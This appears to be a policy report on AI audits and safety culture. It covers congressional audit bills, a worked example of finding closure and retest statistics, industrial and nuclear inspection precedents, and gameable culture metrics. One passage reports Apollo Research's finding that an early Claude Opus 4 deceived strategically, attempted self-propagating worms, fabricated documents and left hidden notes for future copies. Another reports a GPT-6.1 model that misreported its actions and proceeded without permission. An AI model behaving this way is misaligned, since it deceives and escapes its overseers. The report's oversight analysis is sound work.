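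The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors thought that the department lacked the technical expertise to judge these tools and had not consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped. The 17 cases are only potential violations because the auditors, like the students, had trouble telling which tools the law covered. Even so, the difference suggests that the department did not check carefully.

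This evidence shows that a rule can fail before an audit begins, when companies decide whether they need one. It doesn't show how much payment influences an audit's findings, because nobody repeated the audits to check them. The accord leaves companies little room to decide that they don't need an audit, because it names the six it applies to and anyone can ask each of them on January 1 whom it has hired. But companies could still have similar discretion over which models and controls the auditor examines. The accord also requires less publication and independence than the New York law that produced 18 reports.

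### Audit bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to choose evaluators, and they differ mainly in how much control the government would have:

- **The government tests.** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.
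- **The government advises.** The VET AI Act, from senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. A committee would recommend what an evaluator should have to show to be certified, but companies would still choose whether to hire one.
- **States license private verifiers.** The federal draft that Airia described would take this approach and make the audits compulsory.

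The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would do the most to remove the client's influence, because the company would neither choose nor pay the tester. It would also depend on one department having enough skilled staff and staying free of political pressure. The VET AI Act would do little about payment, but it could define a qualified evaluator, which the accord does not.

None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. When the companies signed the accord, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

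According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the administration has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July. If Congress adopted it and the override covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company that broke its published promise to hire an auditor might no longer face a state penalty.

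## Acting on findings and judging whether the culture has changed

The White House accord requires each company to have a team that makes sure problems get fixed, but it sets no deadline for fixes and no method for checking that they worked. Each company has to write those rules itself. The way a company treats bad news is probably the best evidence of its culture that an outsider can get.

### From report to closure

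Suppose that Penhallow, Larkfield's auditor, discovers that the software monitoring Heron misses attacks that a criminal spreads over several accounts. Larkfield could handle the finding like this:

1. Internal audit enters the finding in a log the same day, with the evidence, the model version and a severity grade. The builders can add comments but can't edit or delete the entry.
2. One named manager, who has the budget to fix the fault, becomes its owner and has five working days to accept the finding or dispute it in writing.
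3. The severity grade sets the deadline. A serious finding gets 14 days, or until the next release if that comes sooner. The owner can't extend it.
4. The owner's team fixes the fault and records what it changed.
5. Someone who had no part in the fix repeats the original attack and tries some new ones. If they all fail, internal audit closes the finding.
6. An overdue finding goes automatically to the chief executive, and after another 14 days to the board's risk committee.
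7. Every quarter the directors see each serious finding that is open, overdue or reopened, and each risk that a manager has decided to accept. An acceptance lapses after six months, so somebody has to sign it again.
8. Larkfield publishes the finding and its response after the fix, or after 90 days if there is no fix, and leaves out details that would help an attacker.

The right to accept a risk is the easiest part of the process to abuse, because a manager can quickly clear the log of findings by accepting every risk in it. Someone senior to the risk's owner should therefore have to sign off on each acceptance, and the board should count accepted risks separately from fixed ones.

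### How many closed findings are really closed

After a year, Larkfield's log looks like this:

| Severity | Findings | Marked closed | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Minor | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The launch team will want to tell the board that 75% of the findings are closed. But Larkfield skipped the independent retests when it was busy, so internal audit picks 20 of the 45 closed findings at random and has another team retest them, and six fail.

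That is a failure rate of 30%. If the other closures fail at the same rate, about 13 or 14 of the 45 are unsound (0.3 × 45 = 13.5). Only 31 or 32 of the 60 findings would then really be closed, so the true closure rate would be about 53%.

A sample of 20 gives a rough estimate. The 95% interval runs from 8 to 21 unsound closures, which puts the true rate between 40% and 62%. Six closures have already failed, so the rate can't exceed 39 out of 60, or 65%, even if all 25 untested closures are sound. The estimate may be too high, since a fix can pass a retest and still fail against an attack that nobody tried.

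Larkfield should reopen the six findings and retest the other 25, starting with the serious ones. It should also find out who closed the six. If one manager signed five of them, the problem may be that manager, but if six managers signed one each, managers at Larkfield probably use "closed" to mean something different from what the directors understand by it.

### When evaluators advise against a release

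Advice not to release a model is a harder test of a company than an ordinary fault. The best-documented case is from 2025, when Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

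Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo tested. It reported that the early version was much too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that this explained most of Apollo's results. While investigating, its staff found that they had mistakenly left out the only set of training examples that contained such instructions. They did not think this was the only cause, and they made several changes to the training before the launch.

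It is hard to say how much of this Apollo caused. Anthropic says that its own staff had already noticed largely the same behaviour, so they might have fixed it anyway. When the final model launched, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on it, and relied on similar tests of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. The forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* includes the complaint that this was "a strange choice". The complaint seems fair, because under Larkfield's rules the finding would have stayed open until somebody outside the training team repeated the tests. But the complaint was possible only because Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its own report.

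No clear public case has emerged from 2026 of a company overruling an outside evaluator's advice against a release, perhaps because evaluators usually report results and leave the recommendation to the company. In the nearest case, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic published the result and released the model to its vetted partners. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give the institute the next version, Mythos 5.1, to test before release. Neither side has said that their cooperation is over, and there may be an innocent explanation. But an evaluator who finds a fault in one model can't tell whether the company fixed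 it without seeing the next.

The clearest change to a release in 2026 came from a company's own staff. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Earlier that year, OpenAI's executives had continued their tests despite two employees' warning about poor monitoring. A company can evidently treat similar warnings very differently within months, so a single decision is weak evidence of its culture.

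### Whether inspections change conduct

Economists have better evidence from factories and workshops, where injuries are common enough to count. The effect of an inspection is normally hard to measure, because inspectors tend to visit after an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so a drop after a visit may be due to chance.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and regions. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, and the study found no sign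 that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

They took their figures from insurance claims because employers' own injury logs can mislead. Levine (2012) explained to a committee of Congress that inspectors often make a firm keep better records, which makes its injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few very large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by factories of that size then more than doubled.

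A second programme produced a similar result. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied federal inspections that the regulator had partly allocated at random, and found that inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. It estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. An AI regulator with few inspectors would also have to choose where to send them, but with much less data.

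This is good evidence that outside checks can change what happens at work, but weaker evidence about culture, because a saw guard fitted on an inspector's orders will still prevent injuries five years later, whatever the owner thinks about safety. Levine and his colleagues mention repairs, advice from the inspector and greater awareness of danger as possible causes of the improvement, but they can't tell from their data which ones were responsible. The inspectors also worked for a government that could impose fines, unlike nearly everyone who examines AI companies.

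### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry runs checks that have no legal force. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies' chief executives set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to examine each plant in detail. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and that the government regulator continued its own inspections.

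INPO had other ways to apply pressure. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO could take an unanswered problem to the company's board, and its intervention could lead to a change of executives. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until particular safety problems were resolved. The industry's insurance company considers each plant's rating when it sets premiums.

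It is hard to know how much INPO itself improved safety, because there was no group of American plants without it to compare. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* credits the industry's progress to its leaders, self-regulation, a developing safety culture and better first-line supervisors, which all contributed at roughly the same time. The government also inspected the plants throughout. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a "great success", but as a complement to government, not a substitute.

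AI companies could copy some of this. According to a document held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, nuclear operators accepted INPO because they recognised that one company's accident would hurt them all. AI companies have had a similar reason since the summer of 2026. However, most American electricity companies were not competing for each other's customers when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer was a much smaller commercial threat to them than an OpenAI engineer would be to Anthropic. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with the inspectors but means the public has to trust an organisation whose board consists entirely of industry executives.

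### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that the spread of auditing made organisations more trustworthy. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control and look less at the work itself. The organisation may respond by creating a department that produces documents for the auditors and keeps the auditors away from everyone else. Or the audit may change the work, as people concentrate on whatever they can document. In both cases the audit gives outsiders reassurance that has little basis.

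Power's idea became popular well beyond accounting, as even Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* acknowledges, but its popularity is not evidence that it is right. Power was interpreting a trend more than measuring how often audits fail. The California study is hard to reconcile with any strong version of his argument, because a ritual would not have cut injury costs by a quarter.

The Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 is a real example of what he described. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had spent years on a safety case for it, and the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft, a hot pipe close to where fuel could collect, was in the hazard log as H73. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that H73 was among them. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the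 impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and graded H73 "Tolerable".

Almost every step in Larkfield's procedure existed on paper for the Nimrod, including a log, a severity grade and an outside signature, but nobody had checked the log against the pipe itself. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that auditors of safety cases tend to examine the process and ignore the substance. He wanted the armed forces to write safety cases themselves, with help from maintenance crews, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

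The difference between California and the Nimrod seems to be mostly in what the checkers looked at. The California inspectors visited workplaces, while the people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case had mainly seen a presentation. An AI auditor who only counts the 45 closures in Larkfield's log makes the same mistake as the Nimrod's checkers, because the auditor would have to retest the model to find that about 13 of them are unsound.

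### Signs of culture and how to game them

A company that has a safety culture should behave differently over time. Five signs seem worth tracking, but a determined manager could fake any of them.

| Sign | How to game it | A version that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Close the easy findings quickly and leave the hard ones out of the average | Include the age of open findings, and restart the clock if a retest fails |
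| Repeated findings | Give the same fault a new name each time | Have an outsider decide which findings share a cause |
| Problems that staff raise first | Log hundreds of vague worries, so that one of them matches whatever an auditor finds | Count only dated entries that describe the specific fault |
| Delayed releases | Announce an early date, miss it for ordinary reasons and credit safety | Compare internal plans with the test result that changed them |
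| Anonymous surveys | Hint that a bad score will cost the team its bonus | Have an outsider run the survey and publish every question and the response rate |

Time to fix is the simplest measure to calculate but also the easiest to distort. Suppose Larkfield closed 45 of its 60 findings in an average of ten days, and the other 15 have been open for an average of 200 days. It can truthfully report an average time to fix of ten days, but including the open findings at their current age gives an average of nearly 58 days, which is still rising.

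Of the five, problems that staff raise before outsiders find them are probably the best evidence about culture. If Penhallow finds 20 faults and 12 were already in Larkfield's log, staff had found 60% of them first. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it said Apollo's findings about Opus 4 largely matched its own. An auditor could check such a claim against the dates in the company's records, but readers of a report published afterwards have to take it on trust.

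Concerns that reach the press are ambiguous evidence about a company's safety culture. In November more than two dozen people told a reporter that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it was widening dangerously fast (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). It is encouraging that people at these companies worry about the right things, but employees who trusted their managers to act might have had less reason to talk to the press. An auditor would want to know how many had raised the matter internally first and what answer they got.

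A delayed release costs money, so it is more convincing evidence of a safety culture than a policy document. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is more credible because its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, publicly named the two respects in which the model had got worse. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was already under pressure to slow down. A delay made without such pressure, and against the company's commercial interest, would be stronger evidence. Auditors should also ask whether staff kept using the model inside the company, since delaying the public launch does not reduce the danger from internal use.

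Survey results can improve even when the culture hasn't. Suppose that 20 of Larkfield's 100 safety staff say they are afraid to raise concerns, and ten of those 20 then leave. The next year, ten of the remaining 90 are afraid. The proportion has fallen from 20% to 11%, although nobody who stayed feels any safer. Larkfield should therefore report departures alongside the survey results and have someone independent interview the people who left.

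Larkfield should also expect some of its numbers to get worse at first. If people start reporting faults they used to hide, the log will grow, as injury records did at the American factories. A log that suddenly shrinks should worry the board more. An encouraging pattern would be more reports in total, fewer serious faults that outsiders find first, and fewer failed retests. Faking all three for several years would be rather hard, especially if the auditor chooses what to retest.

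### What the AI Safety Index can show

Outsiders without access to a company's log often turn to published ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies on it. Three companies failed, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI's C (2.28) and Google DeepMind's C (2.01).

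Only one of the 37 headings deals mainly with culture. It covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, judged from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and other outside evidence. It is one of four headings in its area, and the overall grade is the average of six areas. If the experts weighted the four headings equally, a company that went from an F to an A on this one would gain 4.0 ÷ 24, or about 0.17 points overall, which is less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts can choose their own weights, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

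The index is most useful for comparing what companies promise with what they have publicly done. The institute found, for example, that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger limits. Readers can check these signs of how a company behaves when safety becomes burdensome.

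The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't tell a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It also says its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing more, without changing how anyone works.

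Small movements between editions don't mean much either. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute had also added two headings and one expert. The summer edition's evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so its grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The next edition can consider both, though its experts will still not see how many of OpenAI's closed findings would pass a retest.
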